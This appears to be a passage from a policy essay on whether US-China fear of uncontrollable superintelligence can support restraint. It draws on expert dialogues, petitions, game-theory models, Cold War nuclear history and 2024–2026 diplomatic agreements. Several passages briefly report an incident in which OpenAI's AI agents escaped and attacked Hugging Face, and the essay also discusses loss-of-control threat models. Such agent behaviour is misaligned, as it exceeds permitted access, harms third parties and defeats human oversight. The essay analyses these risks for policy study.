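The large number of signatures is hard to interpret because the stated dangers include mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as the loss of control, so a person who feared only for their job had reason to sign. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. That is a fair criticism of an American ban but a much weaker one of a ban that China also keeps, and the statement doesn't limit the prohibition to one country.

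Employees of AI companies published a more cautious petition, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary. The employees warned that AI research might soon speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools, explaining that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

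Some of them went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared an international race to the bottom in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Carroll was making Katja Grace's argument as an employee of the company whose agents had just escaped. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, prints the comment along with a harsh review by Nate Soares of MIRI, who complained that the petition's phrase "emerging risks" could mean a few hacked companies or the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right to choose it, because more people could sign. The ambiguity also makes it impossible to tell how many of the signatories share Carroll's fear.

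Joint statements have one advantage over separate warnings, which is that everyone who signs can see who else has signed and knows that the others can see it too. The danger of losing control is therefore close to common knowledge among the scientists at the dialogues, but not between the two governments. However, the dialogues' statements don't compare a loss of control with a victory for the other side, so they don't show how high the signatories would put C.

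### Routes to Beijing and Washington

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which scientists warned both sides in the Cold War about nuclear weapons, and to the conferences that followed it. Officials who can't judge a technical question may defer to experts who agree across a political divide. A scientist with access to a leader may persuade that leader in person. People who draft official documents may also adopt the scientists' language because they need technical terms.

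There are several signs of shared language. More than 100 experts from 11 countries drew up the first Singapore Consensus on research priorities in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. China's Safety Governance Framework 2.0 lists AI that copies itself and acquires resources, much as the Beijing red lines did eighteen months earlier. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos about "reckless competition" repeats a phrase from Ditchley. This doesn't prove that the scientists were the source, because the phrase is common and the specialists who write Chinese standards can read the same research papers as Bengio and Yao.

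Yao is the best-documented link to the Chinese leadership. He heads two parts of Tsinghua, and in June 2024 Xi Jinping wrote to him to praise his twenty years of teaching and research in China. The letter was about training scientific talent, not the dangers of AI. In March 2024, after the Beijing dialogue, Yao's group had presented its red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. A news report on Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". However, the organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception, and they don't say which officials attended.

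Yao also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to MIRI, the other leaders include Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have both signed statements from the dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the creation of CnAISDA "a significant victory" for the Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe. It added that a conference in Shanghai that July would be an early sign of the body's influence within China.

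The results were modest. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, CnAISDA held a session at the conference with Yao, Hinton and Bengio. The technology site IT之家 (2025) reported that the officials who spoke were a deputy mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre at the national planning agency. At the same session, CAICT, a government research academy, presented safety commitments for Chinese companies, including a new promise to guard against risks from the most advanced AI. Two CAICT staff members had signed the dialogue's statement that week.

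Some of the people who warn about losing control of AI work at the institution that coordinates the industry's promises, which gives them influence. But the promises are voluntary, and the two officials rank far below the Politburo. Nothing in these events shows that Xi changed a decision because a scientist asked him to.

In the United States, the employees' warning reached their companies and then the White House. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition, and that its head, Sam Altman, said he had raised the idea of slowing down with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. Less than seven weeks later, Trump publicly dismissed such warnings, and his September accord with the companies left out the international tools the employees had requested.

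Lawmakers have been more receptive, though they have less power over the race. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the recent hacking by AI agents "a warning shot". States can regulate companies, but they can't negotiate with Beijing. One U.S. senator invited AI scientists from both countries to a public discussion and told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat", according to a transcript on FindTube.

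The United States has also stepped back from the most official attempt at expert agreement, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chaired the report, and twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers to it. The United States had backed the first edition, but it declined to sign the final version of this one after commenting on drafts. Bengio confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026). He called the refusal "largely symbolic", since the scientists could publish without American support. It is still bad news for anyone hoping that agreement among experts will move governments, because the United States is one of the two governments that matter most.

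### How many researchers share the fear

Signatories choose to sign, and the organisers of the dialogues choose whom to invite. The Chinese signatories are not the same few people each time, since eight of the fifteen who signed in Shanghai had not signed an earlier statement. But most signatories are academics or policy specialists. Zhipu, ByteDance and the smaller developer StepFun each appear on at least one list, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot appears on any of the first four. OpenAI and Google are also missing. Many of the people most likely to build superintelligence have therefore not joined their foreign counterparts in warning about it.

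The employees' petition fills that gap only for American companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day it appeared and counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, is among them. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) names no Chinese company among the signatories' employers. Their absence is not surprising, since the petition is a request to the American government, and it is not evidence that Chinese engineers are unconcerned.

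The signatories are a small share of each company's staff. According to an estimate quoted by thezvi and based on LinkedIn's figures for company size, they make up 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. But they include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing was presumably easier for Anthropic's staff because their chief executive had signed too. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some of them expected signing to harm them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note the suspicion that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

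Surveys can include researchers who would not sign a declaration. In autumn 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and they published the results in a journal in 2025. One version of the key question asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent. Another version asked about the same outcome from advances in AI generally, without mentioning control, and the median answer was 5 per cent.

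Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different respondents answered each version, and the mention of control probably brought the danger to mind. The figures show that a large share of researchers take the possibility seriously, but they are too sensitive to wording to measure the risk. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part. The headline results pool everyone who did, so they don't allow a comparison between researchers in China and the United States, which would be needed to establish a shared fear.

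Nor would a 10 per cent risk necessarily stop a government. In Katzke and Futerman's example, it does not.

Some eminent scientists reject the fear altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed their warnings about human extinction. He argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers can build later systems with goals that keep them under control. An official who wants to discount Bengio's advice can therefore cite a colleague of equal standing. But people who doubt the extinction risk can still oppose a race. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, resists what she calls "cult-like deference toward all-powerful computer systems", yet she wants the United States and China to slow down and let their researchers share safety information directly.

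Chinese leaders hear conflicting advice as well. Song-Chun Zhu, who returned from a career in California to run an AI institute in Beijing, also doubts that large language models will produce general intelligence. He belongs to a national body that advises the government, and in 2023 he proposed that China pursue artificial general intelligence with the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. This is advice to hurry, though not a denial that AI could escape control.

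## How one government could come to trust the other's fear

Scientists who sign joint declarations are surer of their colleagues' fear than either government can be of the other's. An American president who came to fear uncontrollable AI would have to guess whether Xi Jinping feared it too, and whether Xi would believe that the president now did. If the answers seemed doubtful enough, the president would race anyway.

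### How sure a government has to be

The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to calculate how much doubt about a rival's restraint is enough to make racing the better bet. Suppose two equally capable countries are in a winner-take-all race, with the settings used earlier, and both put the cost of losing control at C = 2. If the rival holds back, a government gets 0.50 by holding back too and 0.45 by racing, so restraint leaves it 0.05 better off. If the rival races, the government gets −0.06 by holding back and 0.13 by racing, so restraint leaves it 0.19 worse off. Restraint is therefore the better bet only if the chance that the rival holds back is above 0.19 ÷ (0.05 + 0.19), or about 79 per cent.

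The table repeats this for higher values of C. These confidence levels are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Cost of losing control | Gain from restraint if the rival holds back | Loss from restraint if the rival races | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 79% | 42% |
| C = 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 48% | 23% |
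| C = 6 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 13% | None |

Two governments with a C of 2 both prefer joint restraint to every other outcome, yet each would race if it thought the other had a one-in-four chance of racing. With a C of 6, a government would hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. A government that put the odds of its rival racing at fifty-fifty would need a C of about 2.9 to hold back.

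The last column shows that governments can risk trusting a rival more when betrayal would not ruin them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article on why states that want peace still arm, illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still reached opposite conclusions. A leader who believes the AI race is winner-take-all is in the supporters' position and needs far more trust in the rival before holding back.

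### Knowing that the other side knows

Jervis uses an image from Rousseau to explain where the doubt comes from. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one man runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Even though they would all rather have the stag, a hunter may doubt whether the man beside him understands the plan, can resist a passing rabbit or trusts the rest of the group. If he voices his doubt, the others will expect him to run and become more likely to run themselves. Dario Amodei's remarks about careless Chinese developers and Zhong Yan's about careless American ones may have this effect even if both are right.

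Planners can also forget that joint restraint is possible. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did. The American Enterprise Institute's objection that a moratorium on superintelligence would give China an advantage likewise leaves out the case in which neither country builds it.

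Doubts about what the other side believes can be as damaging as doubts about what it wants. Suppose that Washington has a C of 3, so it needs to be 48 per cent sure that Beijing will hold back. It sees a 60 per cent chance that Beijing is equally frightened, which looks like enough. But a frightened Beijing will hold back only if it trusts Washington, and Washington puts the chance of that at 70 per cent. Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing will hold back is therefore 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, so it races. Both governments could race in this way even if each was frightened and thought that the other probably was too.

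Common knowledge would remove the second doubt, along with any further doubts about what each side thinks the other thinks. A public event that both governments watched would help Washington more than a spy's report that Xi is frightened, because Xi wouldn't know about the report.

A joint statement makes it common knowledge that both governments say they fear uncontrollable AI, but not that they do. In the same model, a government with a C of 1 intends to race whatever its rival does, and it gets 0.57 if its rival holds back but 0.28 if its rival races. It therefore has good reason to claim to be frightened. Even a government with a C of 3 that has decided to race out of mistrust would rather its rival held back (0.33 against −0.03), so it would offer the same assurances. Neither government can therefore rely on the other's assurances on their own.

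Company heads have the same difficulty. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men preferred a mutual pause, as players in a trust dilemma do, but neither paused his own company's AI development.

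### Signals that a bluffer would not send

The model can be used to estimate how large a sacrifice a costly signal requires, though this too is a new calculation. Suppose that both countries will race unless one of them does something that fully convinces the other to hold back. The government with a C of 1 would raise its payoff from 0.28 to 0.57 by fooling its rival, so it would sacrifice up to about 0.30 to do so. The government with a C of 3 would keep its side of the bargain and raise its payoff from −0.03 to 0.50, so it would sacrifice up to about 0.53. A sacrifice between those amounts would tell the two governments apart. A safe victory is worth 1, so the smallest convincing sacrifice is nearly a third of the value of winning the race, far more than a government loses by delaying a launch for a few weeks.

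A smaller sacrifice can work if it would hurt a bluffer more than an honest government. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He developed the idea in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, where states can cooperate in a first round before they face a second. A state that cooperates in the first round may benefit immediately, so its signal is the risk it accepts, and it need not waste anything. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, summarise the optimistic view that well-meaning states should always be able to signal with a sacrifice large enough to be credible but not too large to risk. They add that there has been little empirical work on whether real states can.

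Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They are sceptical of sacrifices that a state makes regardless of what it does later, because an aggressive state gains most from looking harmless and so would make them too. They prefer penalties that depend on later behaviour, such as assets placed in escrow that the state would forfeit if it broke its promise. Even then, a state that expected total dominance might be willing to lose the deposit.

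They also warn that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or circumstances, so an honest signal may be out of date in a few years. Fear of AI could fade even faster, because a government might lose it as soon as its own engineers reported that they had solved the problem of control.

Several acts could show that a government feared its own AI, but each has another possible explanation.

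| Act | What it costs | Why a government might do it without the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or withdrawing a powerful model | Sales and perhaps part of a lead | To fix security flaws, or because it is comfortably ahead |
| Disclosing a serious accident in its own country | Prestige | Because the news would leak anyway |
| Admitting foreign inspectors to computing centres | Military and commercial secrets | To inspect the rival's centres in return |
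| Stopping a large training run and letting outsiders check | A chance of winning the race | Because it lacks the chips or the money to continue |

The American government has already done something like the first when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but the models returned within three weeks. A month later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Zhong used it to criticise the United States. A government that saw its rival use an admission against it would be slower to make another.

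Inspection is more promising because an honest government has less to lose from it than a cheat, whose secret project the inspectors might find. Jervis thought it could relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones, though no inspector can guarantee what a government will want in ten years. He also recommended dividing a large bargain into small exchanges, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But AI is hard to inspect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear programmes need distinctive, visible facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would therefore have to see deep into a country's military and economic secrets. Patell and Guest add that a foreign government would need to be sure that the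 systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no others.

A government can also show too much fear. Jervis warns that a state which seems to have no choice but to cooperate invites its partner to demand more. In the model, a government with a C above 8.9 holds back even while its rival races, so a rival that isn't frightened can take the lead without worrying about a response. Very frightened leaders therefore have a reason to seem only moderately frightened, which makes their real views harder to read.

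### Pacing, racing and hidden models

The payoffs so far describe a single decision. Fudenberg and Koh studied what happens when two rivals can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. Their September 2026 paper is about companies that care only about profit. In a footnote, they suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but their model contains no governments.

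Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and institutional readiness, improves at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither company can change. There is no danger while the more advanced company's AI is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the risk per unit of time) can grow as capability gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing AI remains risky until safety catches up.

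Each company's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's profit at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety level just as unattractive as it really is. They compare racing with "pacing", in which the companies advance only as fast as safety does.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
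|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two boundaries | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

When the hazard is low, a company can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get if both companies slowed down permanently. When the hazard is high, a company gains from slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. In the middle range, the companies face a trust dilemma. In one of the paper's examples of this, a company with a small lead would get 0.345 if it kept racing and 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival raced on. That small difference is enough to keep the race going, but the company would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up.

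The model by Roussel and colleagues has the same pattern, though Fudenberg and Koh do not assume that a disaster is worse than bankruptcy. They note companies that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier.

Faster safety research also helps. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.3 leads to racing. If g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard leads to pacing, because companies give up less growth by waiting for safety. But if capability is already far beyond safety, the wait is so long that the companies race despite the danger. Two governments that took too long to trust each other might be in that position.

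Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see any progress. Each company keeps to the speed of safety because it expects a permanent race if anyone catches it cheating, but during the delay a cheater can build a lead that its rival will never close. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. Rivals who face a greater danger can tolerate more secrecy. With the values above for α, β and g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. In the lowest range pacing fails even without a delay, and in the highest range it can survive any delay.

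Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten the delay. METR's staff at Anthropic may do this for one American company. For this to work between governments, Beijing would have to believe METR's reports, and Washington would want an equally credible source inside Chinese laboratories.

A little transparency can be worse than none, according to *Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists published in July. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each company fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and if it is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. When each company would learn slowly that its rival had stopped, both have reason to stop on an agreed date, because waiting for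 confirmation would expose them to the danger for too long. Faster news tempts each company to keep going until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will soon follow.

In the paper's example, a company sees about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Such low trust can be enough for both to stop because disaster is never far away in the example. Stopping together works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. It fails between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, and below about 0.6 stopping becomes the rational choice again. If the result carries over to states, an agreement that let each government slowly confirm the other's restraint might only encourage both to wait.

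### Alarm without trust, 1946 to 1950

Nuclear weapons offer the closest historical test of whether fear of a technology leads rivals to control it. Alarm about them came early, and in June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority over all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy all bombs and then discuss how to enforce the ban, so each government was asking the other to make itself vulnerable first.

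Both governments also kept working on bombs. The United States tested two in the Pacific that July, while the talks continued, and Soviet engineers were already developing their own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Harry Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Scientists had campaigned for control, and both governments had spoken of the danger to humanity, but neither government had taken a risk that a state determined to have the bomb would have refused to take.

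American mistrust of the Soviet Union after 1945 may have been justified. Kydd (2018) concludes in *The Origins of Mistrust*, his book's chapter on 1945 to 1950, that the United States was trustworthy and the Soviet Union was not. If he is right, the two countries were never in a trust dilemma, and no American signal would have produced control. Other scholars see two frightened states that misread each other. The same question arises with AI, because reassurance will achieve nothing if one of the governments would rather win than share restraint.

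### Gorbachev's costly steps

In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This is very close to the argument about superintelligence, and it had the authority of both leaders, but neither government had to give anything up to say it. Reagan had been saying much the same since 1982, and the two countries still had some 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

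Gorbachev's actions were more persuasive, though not all of them persuaded at once. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months, while the United States continued testing. American officials dismissed the pause as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had carried out many tests just beforehand. In 1986 he let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and admitted American inspectors. A year later Gorbachev announced he would cut his armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he completed the withdrawal from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

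Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. When a reporter asked him about the phrase in Moscow in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another time. Kydd uses these years to illustrate his theory, and they fit it well because a state that planned to expand would hardly have given up so much of its position. The Soviet economy was struggling, and some of the cuts saved money, which makes them weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. But he gained no obvious military benefit from admitting inspectors or losing his allies.

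If AI followed this pattern, a joint declaration would be only the beginning. Gorbachev's first gesture convinced few people, because it was like a company briefly delaying one model just after releasing another. He kept making gestures for years, giving up more each time, and the AI race may not leave that much time.

### How a bomb differs from an uncontrolled AI

A nuclear weapon is under its owner's control and endangers the country that built it mainly because another country can retaliate. Between 1945 and 1949 nobody could retaliate in kind, so Americans had more reason to fear future Soviet bombs than their own. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten its builder even if no other country had one. Roussel and colleagues call it a "public cost" for this reason, and contrast it with nuclear weapons. In this respect, fear should restrain an AI race better than it restrained the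 early nuclear race, because a monopoly would not make any country safe.

In other respects the nuclear case was easier. Reagan and Gorbachev both knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and neither had to wonder whether the other believed that nuclear weapons worked. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, let alone lost control of one. Each superpower also had reason to stay afraid as long as the other had missiles, whereas fear of misaligned AI could fade if somebody solved the engineering problem behind it, or thought they had.

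Reagan's plan for a missile shield threatened to end the nuclear stalemate. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed giving up nuclear weapons altogether, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine work on the shield to the laboratory. It was never built on the scale he imagined. A method for controlling superintelligence, which laboratories in both countries are trying to find, could likewise end restraint based on shared fear. Whichever government announced success first would also be telling its rival that it no longer feared losing control of AI.

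## What the two governments have agreed, from nuclear decisions in 2024 to AI incidents in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have endorsed texts about the dangers of AI since November 2023. Ministers made the early agreements and presidents made the later ones, which describe the dangers more vaguely. The best-known commitment, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in 2024, concerns who may decide to use a nuclear weapon. None of the texts limits how capable an AI either country may build.

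### Ministers at Bletchley, diplomats in Geneva

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the meeting. The declaration warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one possible cause. This describes misaligned AI, whether American or Chinese. No agreement between the two governments since then has described the danger as precisely. But neither Raimondo nor Wu had the power to slow a national AI programme, and the declaration committed their countries only to studying the risks and cooperating on policy.

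Two weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, and scholars at Fudan University trace the official dialogue on AI to that summit. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two delegations had different aims. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, supported by agencies with technical expertise. It treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as climate talks had once done. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and saw AI as a question of national security.

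The delegations issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. Neither side mentioned AI escaping its makers' control in its public account. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the meeting stalled and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

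Cooperation was easier at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Both resolutions are non-binding and leave out military AI.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific countries in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government's account contains the same commitment in nearly the same words. The two accounts differ a good deal on other subjects, with the Chinese one focusing on Taiwan and other "red lines" and the American one on trade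 and Chinese support for Russia's arms industry. Officials had therefore probably settled the nuclear sentence before the meeting.

Little is public about how the two governments reached this agreement. The United States had promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China was reluctant to discuss nuclear issues. It had held one round of arms control talks with the Biden administration in November 2023, and it suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. AI gave the Americans another way to raise the subject. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva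 dialogue with producing the later agreement.

The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI systems that might warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend targets. Neither government has said what counts as human control. Giving an officer a few minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation might satisfy the commitment, even though the recommendation would largely determine the decision. The statement has no legal force and doesn't provide for inspection.

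The United States gave up almost nothing in the agreement, because its policy already required what Biden affirmed. China probably gave up little more. Its top leaders keep nuclear decisions to themselves, and its stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which reduces the need for a very fast launch. The promise could become harder to keep. The Pentagon thinks China is preparing to launch some of its missiles on warning of an attack, and a government with only minutes to respond might be tempted to automate the decision. The Soviet Union gave in to a similar temptation when it built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. Xi and Biden did rule out an option, but neither is known to have wanted it.

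The statement is also weak evidence that the two governments fear superintelligence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, governments need little fear to hold back when they would gain little by winning, and handing nuclear decisions to a machine offers far less gain than people expect from superintelligence. The two governments would therefore make the Lima promise whether or not they were particularly afraid of AI.

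Of the four questions, the statement does best on authority, since both presidents made it. It also implies that a country's own AI could be a danger to it, which is more than Trump has conceded in his remarks about the race. But the rule can be explained more simply by each government's wish to keep control of nuclear decisions. Neither lets a general start a nuclear war on his own authority either, and that doesn't mean they expect their generals to rebel. A country could also keep the promise while building a superintelligence it couldn't control. Like the declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, the statement required little of either government.

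Biden left office nine weeks later. American and Chinese experts kept discussing the subject in unofficial meetings. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes one in which the discussion of AI and nuclear weapons started from the Lima statement.

### From a two-year freeze to the Beijing summit

The official dialogue did not resume in 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, China signed a joint declaration that the United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Trump and Xi met at a South Korean air base in October without announcing any talks on AI safety.

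Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 ended what aisafetychina calls a two-year freeze. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments should talk about it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He spoke of developing the technology, governing it better and contributing to "the progress of human civilization", but didn't name any dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. Fudan University (2026) valued the summit for moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework" of strategic dialogue.

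Over the summer, American commentators argued about what the talks should be for. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate. It would cover cyberattacks, help with making weapons and reliability failures, but not export controls, policy on open models or China's access to American models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who stressed that Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to attend whether or not Washington means to win the race, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say as little as possible.

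### The talks before Xi's visit to Washington

The weekend before Xi was due in Washington on 23 September, Bessent met Chinese officials for trade talks that also covered AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry called the discussion of AI the first between the two sides, although they had already discussed it in Geneva.

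The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Citing Bessent, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (2026) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen") that the two sides wanted a hotline and would seek agreement on the main risks, including runaway agents. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, was discussing with Beijing a danger that came from an American company. But he may have meant only agents that engineers can catch and shut down.

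Trade negotiators were an odd choice to handle the subject, given that the Americans had sent security officials and diplomats to Geneva. Bessent can reach agreements because he has Trump's confidence and a regular counterpart in Beijing. But he also negotiates over tariffs and has a say in which chips China may buy, so either government might offer cooperation on safety in exchange for something else.

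The two leaders spoke at the White House on 24 September. Xi said publicly that both countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", a phrase he had used in Shanghai in July. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reads the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, and notes that the two men had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi did not say that China would give anything up to keep AI under human control, and Trump did not say that he agreed with Xi.

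### One agreement under two names

The White House published the results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its version on the 26th. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages one after the other, and they match almost sentence for sentence except in what they call the technology.

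| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Nothing in the Chinese text reflects this. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which announced the dialogue agreement to foreign readers, also uses the ordinary term throughout.

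The Chinese name better describes what the two governments agreed. The American text could suggest that the two presidents had set up a telephone line for use if a superintelligence escaped. But the administration uses the term broadly, so the dialogue could deal only with faked videos and hospital software.

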